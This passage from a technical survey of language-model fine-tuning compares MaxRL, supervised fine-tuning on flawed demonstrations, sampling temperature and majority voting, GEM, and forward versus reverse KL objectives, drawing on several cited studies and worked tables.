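Dymetman calls the argument a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee, and a further experiment complicates it. Training with a small β still collapsed when the model could condition on both earlier tokens and so could represent the filtered model. Starting from the solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the problem, so the cause in that case was the path of training, not the target or the model's capacity.

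### The likelihood of success

Reward training and maximum likelihood look like opposites, but *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects them with a series. Let s be the probability that a model answers a prompt correctly. Ordinary reward training with a reward of 0 or 1 maximises s. One could instead maximise log s, the log-likelihood of success. The standard series for the logarithm gives

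log s = −(1 − s) − (1 − s)²/2 − (1 − s)³/3 − …

The first term is s − 1, which differs from the expected reward only by a constant, so ordinary reward training maximises only this term of the log-likelihood. In each later term, (1 − s)ᵏ is the chance that k independent attempts all fail.

The gradient of log s is the gradient of s divided by s, so prompts on which the model rarely succeeds get more weight. The table gives the weight each objective puts on the gradient of s. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, divides by the standard deviation of the scores for each prompt.

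| Success rate | Expected reward | GRPO | First 16 terms | Full log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

GRPO gives as much weight to prompts the model almost always gets right as to those it almost always gets wrong, whereas the log-likelihood gives extra weight only to the hard ones.

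The method, MaxRL, needs a very small change to the usual algorithm:

1. Sample N answers to a prompt and count the correct ones, K.
2. Add up the gradients of log π for the correct answers.
3. Divide the sum by K. The standard algorithm divides by N.
4. If K is zero, skip the prompt.

On average, this gives the gradient of the first N terms of the series. Sampling more answers therefore brings the objective closer to the full log-likelihood, whereas in ordinary reward training it only reduces noise.

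The paper first tested MaxRL on image classification, where training can also maximise the exact log-likelihood. With enough samples, MaxRL closely matched ordinary cross-entropy training, while standard reward training made little progress from its low starting accuracy. On a set of a million mazes, MaxRL with four attempts per maze outperformed a standard expected-reward method with 128. The researchers also trained a 360-million-parameter model on school arithmetic for up to 50 epochs. Two standard methods peaked after about 10 epochs and lost much of their coverage. MaxRL improved more slowly but overtook them after about 30 epochs.

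They then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested each on four benchmarks. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on first attempts. In seven of the eight tests, it was also more likely than both GRPO and the original model to solve a problem at least once in many attempts.

This extra coverage probably comes from the greater weight on hard prompts. Huang, Yan and colleagues point out that s and log s have gradients in the same direction for any single prompt. So in the 40/20/40 example, MaxRL would follow the same path to 88/11/1 as ordinary reward training, but at a different speed.

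MaxRL also minimises a forward KL. Let s be the probability that the model answers correctly, and let π⁺ be the distribution of its own correct answers, so that π⁺(y) = π(y)/s for each correct y. Then log π⁺(y) − log π(y) = −log s for every correct answer, so KL(π⁺‖π) = −log s. Ordinary reward training approximates this forward KL, and with a KL penalty it minimises a reverse KL to a different target, so the direction means little unless the target is also named.

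Minimising cross-entropy on demonstrations, as SFT does, maximises the log-likelihood that the model writes what a demonstrator wrote. MaxRL also maximises a log-likelihood, but of the model writing any correct answer. The two objectives rank the models from the earlier example in opposite orders.

| Model (brief/verbose/wrong) | Loss on demonstrations | Loss on success, −log s |
|---|---|---|
| 60/25/15 | 0.938 | 0.163 |
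| 98/1/1 | 1.854 | 0.010 |

The second loss requires a checker that can recognise a correct answer in any wording. MaxRL also applies only to rewards of 0 and 1, so it doesn't directly cover essays or advice, where people disagree about what counts as success.

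## Whether trained models repeat demonstrated errors, and whether sampling removes them

In theory, if 15 percent of demonstrations are wrong, 15 percent of the model's answers will also be wrong, provided that training reaches the minimum of the population loss and sampling uses the model's unmodified probabilities. In experiments, models trained on more wrong answers make more mistakes, but their error rate seldom matches the rate in the demonstrations.

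### Errors within prompts and between prompts

Demonstrators who are wrong 15 percent of the time may slip at random, so that any prompt has a 15 percent chance of a wrong answer, or they may always get the same 15 percent of prompts wrong, such as all multiplications with negative numbers. A model that matches them is wrong on 15 percent of questions in both cases. But if someone asks it the same question 100 times, about 15 of the answers are wrong when the demonstrators' errors were random, while either all or none are wrong when the errors were always on the same prompts.

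A dataset with one demonstration per prompt doesn't directly show which kind of error it contains, so the model's distribution for a new prompt depends on how it generalises from similar prompts. If the model can't distinguish the prompts with wrong answers from the rest, as in the earlier example of 1,000 multiplications, it does best by giving every new prompt the same probability of a wrong answer. If the prompts with wrong answers share a feature that the network can detect, the model learns to answer prompts with that feature wrongly.

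The sampling method also matters. Most programs let the user set a temperature, T, and divide every logit by it before applying the softmax. This raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the more likely tokens, and at temperature zero the program always picks the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding.

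The table gives the predicted share of wrong answers when errors are mixed within prompts, assuming every question has one right answer and one usual wrong answer, each a single token long.

| Wrong demonstrations | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.6 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.5% | 0 |
| 25% | 25% | 14% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | tie |
| 75% | 75% | 86% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 97.5% | 100% |

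If some prompts are always demonstrated wrongly and the rest always correctly, and the model can tell the two groups apart, its share of wrong answers equals the share of wrong demonstrations at any sampling temperature.

The three studies below that varied the share of wrong demonstrations all sampled at a temperature of 0.6 or zero, so none of them directly tests the prediction that a trained model's error rate equals the error rate in its demonstrations. The 2020 study of Reddit summaries also sampled at temperature zero.

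### Wrong solutions with mostly correct steps

He, Yin and Peng (2024), in *Guiding Through Complexity*, collected 42,274 hard mathematics problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. They built training sets with one solution per problem and varied the share of incorrect solutions from 0 to 100 percent. The student model was Llama-3-8B, which they had first fine-tuned on about 164,000 easier problems.

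The student's accuracy hardly depended on the share of incorrect solutions. On the MATH benchmark, it scored 47.4 percent when 20 percent of the solutions were wrong, 47.8 percent when half were, and 44.8 percent when 90 percent were. The paper gives a score of 43.2 percent when 80 percent were wrong, but this may be a misprint, because it lists the same results on all five benchmarks for a different mixture of data. As the share of wrong solutions varied from 0 to 100 percent, the best and worst MATH scores were 4.6 points apart.

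A model that copied the rate of wrong final answers would have lost most of its accuracy over this range. The test problems differ from the training problems, so the two error rates aren't strictly comparable. The student's earlier training also probably accounts for some of its accuracy. Even so, it is hard to explain why accuracy stayed nearly flat if SFT imitates whole solutions.

This is easier to explain if SFT imitates individual steps. He et al. counted the faulty steps in 60 incorrect solutions from each of several teacher models. They did not count a step as faulty if its logic was sound and its only flaw was a wrong number from an earlier step. In GPT-4o-mini's incorrect solutions, only 11.7 percent of the steps were faulty. If 90 percent of the solutions in a dataset are wrong in this way, only about one step in ten is faulty. Cross-entropy is a sum over tokens, so the student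 mostly trains on sound reasoning.

Some rough arithmetic shows how such a student could outperform its demonstrations. Suppose a solution has 13 steps, about the average here, and the student gets each step wrong 10.5 percent of the time, independently of the others. Then 24 percent of its solutions have no errors. If each step has one right and one wrong option, sampling at temperature 0.6, as He and colleagues did, cuts the error rate per step to 2.7 percent, and 70 percent of solutions have no errors. Real steps are not independent or limited to two options, but low-temperature sampling could plausibly remove many errors that the student makes less than half the time at a given step.

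Students did much worse when the teacher's faults were more frequent. The table compares students trained on solutions to hard problems from three teachers. All the students also trained on solutions to easier subproblems, and 10 percent of those solutions were wrong.

| Teacher | Wrong solutions | Faulty steps in wrong solutions | Student's accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 11.7% | 46.8% |
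| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 82% | 30.2% | 31.2% |
| Command-R (March 2024) | about 90% | 62.6% | 24.6% |

The Command-R solutions contain more faulty steps than sound ones, so favouring the most common kind of step no longer helps. However, the teachers also differ in style and in which problems they get wrong, and either difference could affect the student.

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) make a cleaner comparison in *Shape of Thought*, because one teacher, Gemma-2-27B-IT, wrote both the ordinary and the severe errors. They sampled its solutions to the MATH training problems and separated them by whether the final answer was right. They also prompted it to write thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas. They then fine-tuned the much smaller Gemma-2-2B and tested it with greedy decoding.

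| Training solutions | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| All with correct final answers | 23% |
| 25% thoroughly flawed | 18% |
| 50% thoroughly flawed | 14% |
| 75% thoroughly flawed | 12% |
| 100% thoroughly flawed | 8% |
| All with ordinary wrong final answers | 19% |
| Human-written, all correct | 17% |

Every solution in two of these datasets has a wrong final answer, yet training on one led to 19 percent accuracy and training on the other led to 8 percent, so the severity of the errors matters even when the same teacher produced the solutions. The final answer is also an unreliable guide to the quality of the reasoning. The researchers read ten of the teacher's solutions with wrong final answers and found that six had only minor problems. They also read ten with correct final answers, and four were fundamentally flawed.

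The fall from 23 to 8 percent is close to a straight line. If accuracy fell in exact proportion to the share of flawed solutions, it would be 19.3, 15.5 and 11.8 percent at the three intermediate doses. The measured values are within two points of these, about the variation expected by chance on a test of 500 problems. Greedy decoding can still produce a gradual decline across problems, even though it would produce a sudden drop at 50 percent on a two-way choice. Problems differ in how strongly the model favours the right step, so a growing share of flawed solutions changes its first choice on one problem after another. Each score is the highest that the model reached during training, which probably inflates them all slightly.

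Training on human-written solutions, all of them correct, led to lower accuracy than training on ordinary wrong ones. Chandra and colleagues attribute this to how much the human solutions differed from the student's own way of writing. The student's loss started at 0.86 on the human solutions and at 0.55 to 0.59 on the teacher's. After the teacher paraphrased the human solutions, accuracy rose from 17 to 20 percent. A dataset's usefulness therefore depends on several properties, and its share of errors can be a minor one.

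In another experiment, the models had to reach a target number by combining three or four given numbers. Without examples in the prompt, the three base models solved none of these puzzles. After training only on attempts that had missed the target, they solved between 16 and 21 percent. After training on successful attempts, they solved between 34 and 38 percent. So a model can learn to give right answers from demonstrations that are all wrong, although it solves about twice as many puzzles after training on correct ones.

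### Wrong answers in shorter replies

For questions that don't need long chains of reasoning, a model's errors follow those in its demonstrations more closely. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in each of four fields and varied the share of wrong answers. Each model answered questions at temperature zero, and another language model graded the answers. The table gives the number of answers, out of about 100, that the grader rated poor or dangerous. All the wrong demonstrations in these runs contain obvious errors.

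| Wrong demonstrations | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |

In these figures, up to a quarter of the demonstrations could be wrong with almost no effect on the number of bad answers. This doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that 10 to 25 percent incorrect data "dramatically" harms performance in the field.

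The pattern resembles the prediction for greedy decoding, with few errors while most demonstrations are right and many once most are wrong, but errors rise later and more gradually than predicted. When half the demonstrations were wrong, right and wrong answers should have tied, yet about nine answers in ten were still acceptable. The model made fewer mistakes than its demonstrators largely because GPT-4o could already answer nearly all such questions before fine-tuning, and a single pass over 6,000 examples probably didn't erase that ability.

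The models did imitate the demonstrations in other ways. Before fine-tuning, the grader rated 89 of the finance answers and 78 of the legal ones excellent. After fine-tuning on data with only 10 percent obvious errors, it rated 16 and 9 excellent, and nearly all the others good. The correct demonstrations may have been plainer than what GPT-4o writes by default. If so, the models learned a quality that all the demonstrations shared, but not the errors that only a few of them contained.

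Subtle errors had less effect than obvious ones when they made up the same share of the demonstrations. When 75 percent of the legal demonstrations were subtly wrong, 10 answers were poor or dangerous, compared with 41 for obvious errors. Some of this gap could be due to subtle errors that the grader missed, though it caught some of them, rejecting 85 answers when 90 percent of the demonstrations were subtly wrong.

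### Errors that nobody demonstrated

A model can also give wrong answers after training only on right ones. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 6,615 school science questions with only their correct answers. Its accuracy on new multiple-choice questions rose from 60 to 66 percent, so it still chose a wrong answer 34 percent of the time.

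To see why, the researchers tracked how likely the model found different continuations of the test questions. During training, correct answers became more likely, while unrelated text and irrelevant answers taken from other questions became less likely. But the most likely wrong option lost very little probability. For the question "What can a flower become?", where the right answer is "a fruit", training teaches the model to expect a short noun phrase about plants, and the wrong answer "a leaf" is also one.

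SFT directly lowers the logits of wrong tokens only on the training questions. On a new question, it changes the probabilities of wrong answers only through the shared parameters. A plausible wrong answer has much in common with a right one, so training that makes right answers more likely can also make plausible wrong ones more likely. This probably also explains the rise in the probability of rejected answers that Tajwar and colleagues found.

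Hamdan and Yuret trained a second copy of the base model on wrong answers to the same questions. They then scored each option by its log-likelihood under the copy trained on right answers minus its log-likelihood under the copy trained on wrong ones. This raised accuracy to 81 percent. Increasing the wrong examples from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 points, which is too much for the model to have learned from 64 false statements about science. The model must already have contained information that separates right answers from plausible wrong ones, and SFT on correct answers had made little use of it. The method can rank options but can't easily write an answer, so it is more useful for revealing this problem than for fixing it.

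The identity allows for this result because it places the minimum at zero wrong answers only over the population of prompts, and only for a model that can represent the demonstrators and has enough data to learn from. A low temperature doesn't help with these errors either, because the test already takes the most likely option, which is wrong on a third of the questions.

### Few demonstrations and narrow output

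*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that SFT made a model's answers less varied, although forward KL is mode-covering and might be expected to keep them varied. Li, Chen and colleagues drew 32 answers to each of 100 questions and measured how much the answers to the same question differed, on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama-3.1-8B scored 73.6 before fine-tuning, with example answers in its prompt, and 71.1 after fine-tuning with cross-entropy. An earlier version, *Entropic Distribution Matching for Supervised Fine-tuning of LLMs*, attributes the loss to overfitting, because cross-entropy forces a model to mimic the dataset too closely.

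Training on a finite dataset makes a model cover p̂, the dataset's own distribution, so the model can still become narrower than the demonstrators' distribution. If each prompt has one demonstration, a model covers p̂ completely by always giving the demonstrated answer, and every pass over the data pushes that answer's probability closer to 100 percent. Li and colleagues make the same point in an appendix. They accept that cross-entropy matches the demonstrators' distribution when samples are abundant, as in pretraining, but say that SFT datasets are too small for this.

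Their measurements don't prove overfitting, though. The drop from 73.6 to 71.1 is small, and a model that matched p perfectly would also show a drop if the demonstrators' answers were less varied than the pretrained model's. Overfitting would push the model's entropy below its cross-entropy on fresh demonstrations, but in the OLMo 2 comparison described earlier, the two stayed close after SFT. Whether SFT overfits therefore probably depends on the dataset and the number of passes. Li and colleagues made three passes over 61,135 demonstrations in their main experiments.

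Their remedy, GEM, changes the first term of the cross-entropy gradient, πₖ − pₖ. The basic form of GEM uses

qₖ − pₖ, with qₖ = πₖ^(1/β) / Σⱼ πⱼ^(1/β)

For β below 1, q is a sharpened copy of the model's own distribution, so tokens with low probability under the model lose less than they would under cross-entropy. The gradient also shrinks sooner. If the model gives the demonstrated token 99 percent probability and a single alternative 1 percent, the gradient has a size of 0.0014 at β = 0.7, the value used in most of the experiments, compared with 0.01 for cross-entropy.

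With abundant data, training settles where q = p, and solving this for π gives

π*(y) = p(y)^β / Σ p(y′)^β

Li and colleagues show that this also minimises a reverse KL with an entropy bonus. If we treat each kind of answer in the 60/25/15 example as a single token, the target at β = 0.7 is 52/28/20. GEM therefore preserves variety of every kind, including errors, whose share rises from 15 to 20 percent.

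The formula for π* is also the demonstrators' distribution at a temperature of 1/β, here 1.43. So at the minimum, GEM gives the same result as ordinary SFT sampled at that temperature. Li and colleagues object to raising the temperature because it makes nonsensical tokens more likely, and say that GEM avoids this. Any such advantage must come from training that stops short of the minimum or has too little data, which are the conditions GEM was designed for.

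The GEM model's greater variety helped when the models made many attempts at each problem. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, both models solved about 33 percent of the problems with a single attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, the model trained with cross-entropy solved 75.5 percent at least once, and the GEM model solved 82.5 percent.

### Lowering the temperature

When the demonstrations for a single prompt include both right and wrong answers, and the right answer is the most common one, sampling at a lower temperature removes many of the errors without further training. A temperature of 0.5, applied to whole answers, squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. For the 60/25/15 model, the squares are 0.36, 0.0625 and 0.0225, which rescale to about 81/14/5. Lowering the temperature can therefore make a perfect imitator more accurate than its demonstrators,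 who are wrong 15 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for the model.

Lowering the temperature favours common answers, as reverse KL does, and both fail when the most common answer is wrong. If 70 percent of demonstrators make the same mistake, a temperature of 0.5 raises the error rate to 84 percent, and greedy decoding raises it to 100 percent.

Greedy decoding can also fail when most demonstrators are right. Suppose 60 percent give the correct answer, spread evenly over six wordings at 10 percent each, while 40 percent give a wrong answer in a single wording. If all seven wordings start with different tokens, the most probable first token begins the wrong answer, so greedy decoding always produces the wrong answer.

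| Temperature | Correct, all six wordings | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 73% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 98% |
| 0 (greedy) | 0 | 100% |

The result depends on where the wordings diverge. If all six correct wordings start with the same token, that token has a probability of 60 percent and greedy decoding chooses it. Programs apply temperature to one token at a time, so at a temperature of 0.5 the model would be right 69 percent of the time. If the same temperature were applied to whole answers, the model would still be right only 27 percent of the time. A low temperature can therefore help or harm depending on details as minor as whether answers open with "The".

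### Taking a vote

Voting avoids the problem with wordings. A program draws several answers to the same question, extracts the final result from each, and returns the most common result. If a model is right 85 percent of the time and its answers are independent, a majority of five is right when at least three of them are:

0.85⁵ + 5 × 0.85⁴ × 0.15 + 10 × 0.85³ × 0.15² = 0.97

In the example with six wordings, all the correct answers count towards the same result. A vote of five samples is right 68 percent of the time, and a vote of 101 is right 98 percent. This works only if the samples keep the demonstrators' proportions. When a temperature of 0.5 is applied to whole answers, each sample is right only 27 percent of the time, and a vote of five is right 13 percent.

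Voting doesn't help if most demonstrators make the same mistake. If 30 percent of answers are right and the rest all give the same wrong answer, a majority vote of five answers is right 16 percent of the time. If the wrong answers are scattered, the right one can still win. Given enough votes, a correct answer that appears 30 percent of the time easily beats 70 different mistakes that each appear 1 percent of the time.

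Voting also does not help with errors that are split between prompts. The table compares the methods on two models that are both wrong 15 percent of the time at temperature 1. Each question has one right and one wrong answer.

| Method | Wrong answers, errors within prompts | Wrong answers, errors between prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One answer at temperature 1 | 15% | 15% |
| One answer at temperature 0.5 | 3% | 15% |
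| Greedy decoding | 0 | 15% |
| Majority of five | 3% | 15% |

Real models make both kinds of error. Li and colleagues tested their cross-entropy model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. It was right 49.7 percent of the time with greedy decoding and 67.3 percent with a vote of 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.6. The vote helped because the most probable chain of tokens often doesn't lead to the most common result, as with the six wordings. At least one of the 16 answers was correct for 88.8 percent of the problems. So for about a fifth of the problems, the model found the right answer at least once but the vote didn't select it, and for about another ninth, all 16 answers were wrong. We can't tell from these numbers how many of the mistakes came from the demonstrations, because nobody had measured the error rate in the training data.

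Voting also requires results that a program can compare, such as arithmetic answers. Sixteen essays on the same subject have no obvious majority.

### An experiment that could settle the question

The existing studies do not settle why models depart from the demonstrated error rate. It may be because the models could already produce the right answers, because long solutions consist mostly of correct steps, or because the researchers sampled at low temperatures. A more basic reason may be that neural networks learn consistent patterns before they fit noise, as research cited by Chandra and colleagues found. This would keep error rates below the demonstrated rate at least early in training.

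Researchers could separate these explanations with a task that no pretrained model knows, such as an invented operation on pairs of numbers. Each answer would be a single token, and each question would have one right answer and one wrong answer produced by a simple rule, for instance adding one to the right answer. The share of wrong demonstrations would range from 5 to 90 percent across datasets. In some datasets the errors would fall at random, and in others they would fall on questions with a visible feature, such as an even first number. The researchers would read the model's probabilities directly on new questions, so sampling temperature couldn't affect the measurement.

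If training reaches the population minimum, each model should give the wrong answer the same probability as the demonstrators do. With randomly placed errors at a dose of 15 percent, that probability should be 15 percent on every new question. With errors tied to even numbers, it should be 100 percent on questions with that feature and zero on the others. If models still gave errors less probability than the demonstrators did at low doses as the dataset grew, this would mean that networks smooth away rare errors, contrary to the identity's prediction for a model that can represent its demonstrators.

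Repeating the experiment with ordinary multiplication would show how much prior knowledge protects a model from copying errors, and repeating it with multi-step solutions would show how much correct intermediate work helps. Comparing one training pass with ten would test the claim about overfitting. After ten passes, a model that memorises the training questions should assign a probability near 1 to each demonstrated answer, right or wrong.

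## Whether the choice of objective matters when the data are the same

Experiments that change the training objective while keeping the data fixed often find large differences, but their results conflict on which direction of KL is better. Much of the conflict depends on whether KL is used to teach the model something new or to limit how much it changes, and on how often the model already gave the target answers before training.

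### Learning from the same preferences

In 2024, Tajwar and colleagues asked whether developers need reinforcement learning to train models on people's preferences, or supervised methods are enough. All the methods they compared start with the same pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but they differ in two ways. Some sample new answers during training and score them with a reward model fitted to those pairs. Some also use a negative gradient, which directly lowers the probability of bad answers.

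| Method | New samples | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the preferred answers | No | No |
| Best-of-n or reward-weighted SFT, fixed answers | No | No |
| Best-of-n or reward-weighted SFT, new samples | Yes | No |
| DPO and IPO, a variant with a squared-error loss | No | Yes |
| PPO and REINFORCE, two reinforcement learning algorithms | Yes | Yes |

In reinforcement learning, the negative gradient comes from subtracting the average reward. If three answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, their weights become 0.3, 0 and −0.3, so training makes the last one less probable.

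The data are the same only in that every method relies on the same judgements. A method that samples new answers trains on texts that the other methods don't use.

In the simplest task, an artificial one, a transformer with 0.9 million parameters received one token and wrote ten, each from a vocabulary of 100. Each token's reward was highest at one point in the vocabulary and fell off on both sides, and the answer's reward was the average over its tokens. The best token was number 20 in the easier version, close to the ones the reference model wrote most often, and number 70 in the other. The formula for the reference distribution makes token 20 about eight times as likely as token 70. Over ten independent tokens, this makes a perfect answer about a billion times as likely in the easier version.

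The researchers then fine-tuned language models with rewards based on length, so they could measure the true reward exactly. One task rewarded the shortest possible answers, which the reference model rarely wrote, and another rewarded answers of average length. A third also rewarded short answers, but 95 percent of its preference data were answers cut to random, mostly short lengths, so the data overlapped little with what the reference model wrote.

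| Training | Artificial task, best token 70 (reward, at most 1) | Shortest answers (length) | Shortest answers, truncated data (length) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO or DPO, fixed answers | 0.82 | 1.0 | 11.8 |
| PPO | 0.92 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
| Reward-weighted SFT, new samples | 0.88 | 65.5 | 15.8 |
| IPO or DPO, new samples | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Combining new samples with a negative gradient gave the best or tied-best result on every task. New samples alone did not always help, since DPO on fixed answers produced much shorter answers than PPO or reward-weighted SFT on the ordinary short-answer task. Several of these averages are uncertain. For example, PPO's average length of 20.5 has a reported spread of 25.4.

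SFT on the preferred answers did much worse than DPO when the reward favoured short answers, but about as well when it favoured answers of average length. In the artificial task, the gap between IPO and the best supervised method was likewise smaller when the best token was number 20. When answers in that setting were one token long, best-of-n SFT beat IPO. Tajwar and colleagues conclude that plain supervised training can be enough when the reference model already makes good answers likely and the preference data cover them.

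They also varied how fresh the samples were by having the model write 64 to 256 answers at a time and train on them in groups of 64. With larger batches, the later updates used answers from an earlier version of the model. This slowed learning when good answers were rare, but made little difference when the reward favoured average length. Training twice on each sample helped best-of-n SFT learn more from a limited number of samples, but many repeats hurt it. PPO did about as well with eight passes as with one, because it limits the influence of samples that no longer fit the current model.

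Experiments with ordinary requests gave similar results. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for preference training, a model with 1.4 billion parameters got higher reward when it trained on fresher samples. On both AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback, a dataset with answers from several strong models, DPO improved on the reference model by much more than SFT on the preferred answers did. These tests used reward models instead of human judges, so some of the gains may reflect the reward models' biases.

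The negative gradient doesn't always make the preferred answer more likely. On AlpacaFarm, DPO lowered the probability of both answers in a pair, and answers outside the pair became more likely. On UltraFeedback, where a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on pairs whose answers differed more, the preferred answer became more likely and the rejected one less likely. SFT, which raises the probability of both answers, hardly changed the gap between them.

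### Why this was not a test of KL direction

Tajwar and colleagues attribute these results to the direction of the KL divergence. They classify methods that sample new answers as minimising reverse KL, and weighted SFT on fixed answers as minimising forward KL. But the experiments varied the sampling and the negative gradient, and did not vary the direction of KL by itself.

Reward-weighted SFT on new samples shows why the two are hard to separate. In each round the model trains on its own answers, weighted by e^(r/β), and so minimises a forward KL to the distribution π_old e^(r/β)/Z. The next round starts from the result. If training fits the target perfectly each time, the distribution after k rounds is

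π_k = π_ref e^(kr/β) / Z_k

In the earlier example of two equally common answers with rewards of 1 and 0.9, the second answer has 47.5 percent of the probability after one round at β = 1 and 0.7 percent after 50 rounds. Every round minimised a forward KL, but the model still concentrated on one answer because the target moved between rounds. The proof that classes this method with reverse KL assumes that the method optimises the same penalised reward as reinforcement learning.

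A separate theoretical comparison does isolate the direction of the KL divergence. It assumes that the model has one logit per answer and can represent its target, so both divergences have the same minimum. It then compares a single training step towards that minimum under each divergence, using the two gradients given earlier.

Suppose the target gives 40 percent each to two good answers, while the model gives one of them 10 percent and the other 1 percent. With a learning rate of 1, and apart from a constant that is the same for every answer, one gradient step on forward KL adds 0.30 to the log-probability of the first answer and 0.39 to that of the second, which narrows the gap between them. A step on reverse KL adds 0.25 and 0.05, which widens it. A developer who stops reverse KL training early would therefore get a model that favours the first answer and rarely gives the second, even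 though training to the end with either divergence would give each answer 40 percent.

Tajwar and colleagues also prove that reverse KL can shift probability between answers faster than forward KL, but only if the model already gives those answers enough probability. Suppose the target gives two answers probabilities of 30 and 10 percent, and the model gives them equal probabilities. Reverse KL changes their ratio faster only if the model gives each answer more than (0.3 − 0.1)/log 3, or 18 percent. If the model gives each answer 30 percent, the log of the ratio changes by 0.33 under reverse KL and 0.20 under forward KL. If it gives each 1 percent, the changes are 0.011 and 0.20.

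### A direct test on new facts

Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, ran an experiment that changed the direction and kept the training texts the same. Their method, gold-conditioned distillation, uses one model as both teacher and student:

1. Give the student a question, and give the teacher the same question together with the demonstrated answer.
2. Run both along the demonstrated answer, and record their next-token probabilities at each position.
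3. Train the student to lower KL(teacher‖student), averaged over the positions.
4. Move the teacher's parameters 1 percent of the way towards the student's, and repeat.

The method uses the same demonstrations and forward KL as SFT, but its target for each token is the teacher's whole distribution instead of the single demonstrated token. Neither the teacher nor the student generates text during training.

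The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 400 question-and-answer pairs about news more recent than its pretraining data, and tested it on reworded versions of the same questions. They separately trained it on 4,046 examples of calling software tools. Before training, the model answered 1.5 percent of the news questions and 34.0 percent of the tool questions correctly.

They then reversed the divergence and kept every other setting the same. As a further comparison, Zhu and colleagues ran self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT; Shenfeld and others, 2026) with forward KL. SDFT also uses a teacher that sees the answer, but it compares the teacher's and student's distributions along answers that the student writes. Each cell gives the accuracy on news questions, then on tool use.

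| Text along which the models run | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated answers | 38.0% / 66.3% | 11.0% / 55.7% |
| Student's own answers | 10.3% / 55.7% | not tested |

Ordinary SFT scored 36.8 and 60.8 percent. Compared with forward KL on demonstrated answers, reversing the divergence lowered accuracy by almost the same amount as switching to the student's own answers.

The gap between forward and reverse KL on the news questions is far too large to come from the choice of 400 test questions. The evidence from tool use is weaker because that test has only 97 questions, and the gap amounts to about ten of them. No single run on 97 questions can score exactly 66.3 percent, though that figure is close to the five-run average of 66.7 percent. The researchers don't report repeated runs for reverse KL.

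### Why reverse KL is slow to teach new answers

Luong and colleagues' gradient formula implies that reverse KL barely updates an answer that the model almost never gives. To see how much this slows training, suppose the teacher gives the right token 90 percent probability and a single wrong token 10 percent, and training adjusts the student's two logits directly in small steps. The table shows how the gradient and the time to reach 50 percent on the right token depend on the student's starting probability for that token, with a learning rate of 0.01.

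| Student's initial probability | Gradient, forward KL | Gradient, reverse KL | Steps to 50%, forward KL | Steps to 50%, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 180 | 200 |
| 1% | 0.89 | 0.067 | 320 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.009 | 450 | 6,400 |
| 0.01% | 0.90 | 0.001 | 580 | 49,000 |

Each tenfold drop in the initial probability adds about 130 steps under forward KL, but under reverse KL it eventually multiplies the number of steps by almost ten. Once the student has reached 50 percent, reverse KL is faster, taking about 240 steps to reach 80 percent, compared with about 340 under forward KL.

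This fits the experiment. The model knew almost none of the news but could already answer a third of the tool questions, and reverse KL did much worse on the news. Training was also short: with 32 examples per update and four passes over the data, the model received about 50 updates on the news and about 500 on tool use. The news result may therefore reflect how fast reverse KL learns rather than where it would end up. Zhu and colleagues didn't tune the learning rate separately for reverse KL, and they trained with AdamW, which rescales gradients, so the step counts above don't carry over directly.

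Sampling from the student causes a similar problem, because training rarely reaches the prefixes of an answer that the student seldom writes. With forward KL, SDFT can still teach the first token of such an answer at full strength, because the first prefix is just the question. After that, the student's mistakes lead it away from the demonstrated answer, and the teacher has to predict the next token from text that is already wrong. Zhu and colleagues tried SDFT on the news at several learning rates between 0.00002 and 0.0003, and even the best did worse than their own method.

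This seems to contradict the 2024 study, where new samples helped most when good answers were rare, but the difference may come from the tasks. When shorter answers get a higher reward, a model that writes 200-word answers can learn from an attempt with 180 words, then from one with 160, and eventually produce answers it would never have written at the start. A model can't improve gradually like this on a news question, because one wrong name is no closer to the right one than another.

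Luong and colleagues' distillation experiments also seem to conflict, since reverse KL beat forward KL on fixed answers. Their students were several times smaller than their teachers and couldn't match them, and dropping part of the target can help in that case. In the news experiment, the teacher and student were the same size, and the student lacked only the facts. These results suggest that neither divergence is better in both situations.

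### KL as a penalty

In reward training, KL usually serves the opposite purpose of keeping the model close to what it already does. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared forward and reverse KL for this purpose in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 12,000 mathematics problems with an automatic checker and penalised divergence from the original model. The table shows the estimated chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts.

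| Benchmark | Forward KL penalty | Reverse KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.6% | 84.8% |
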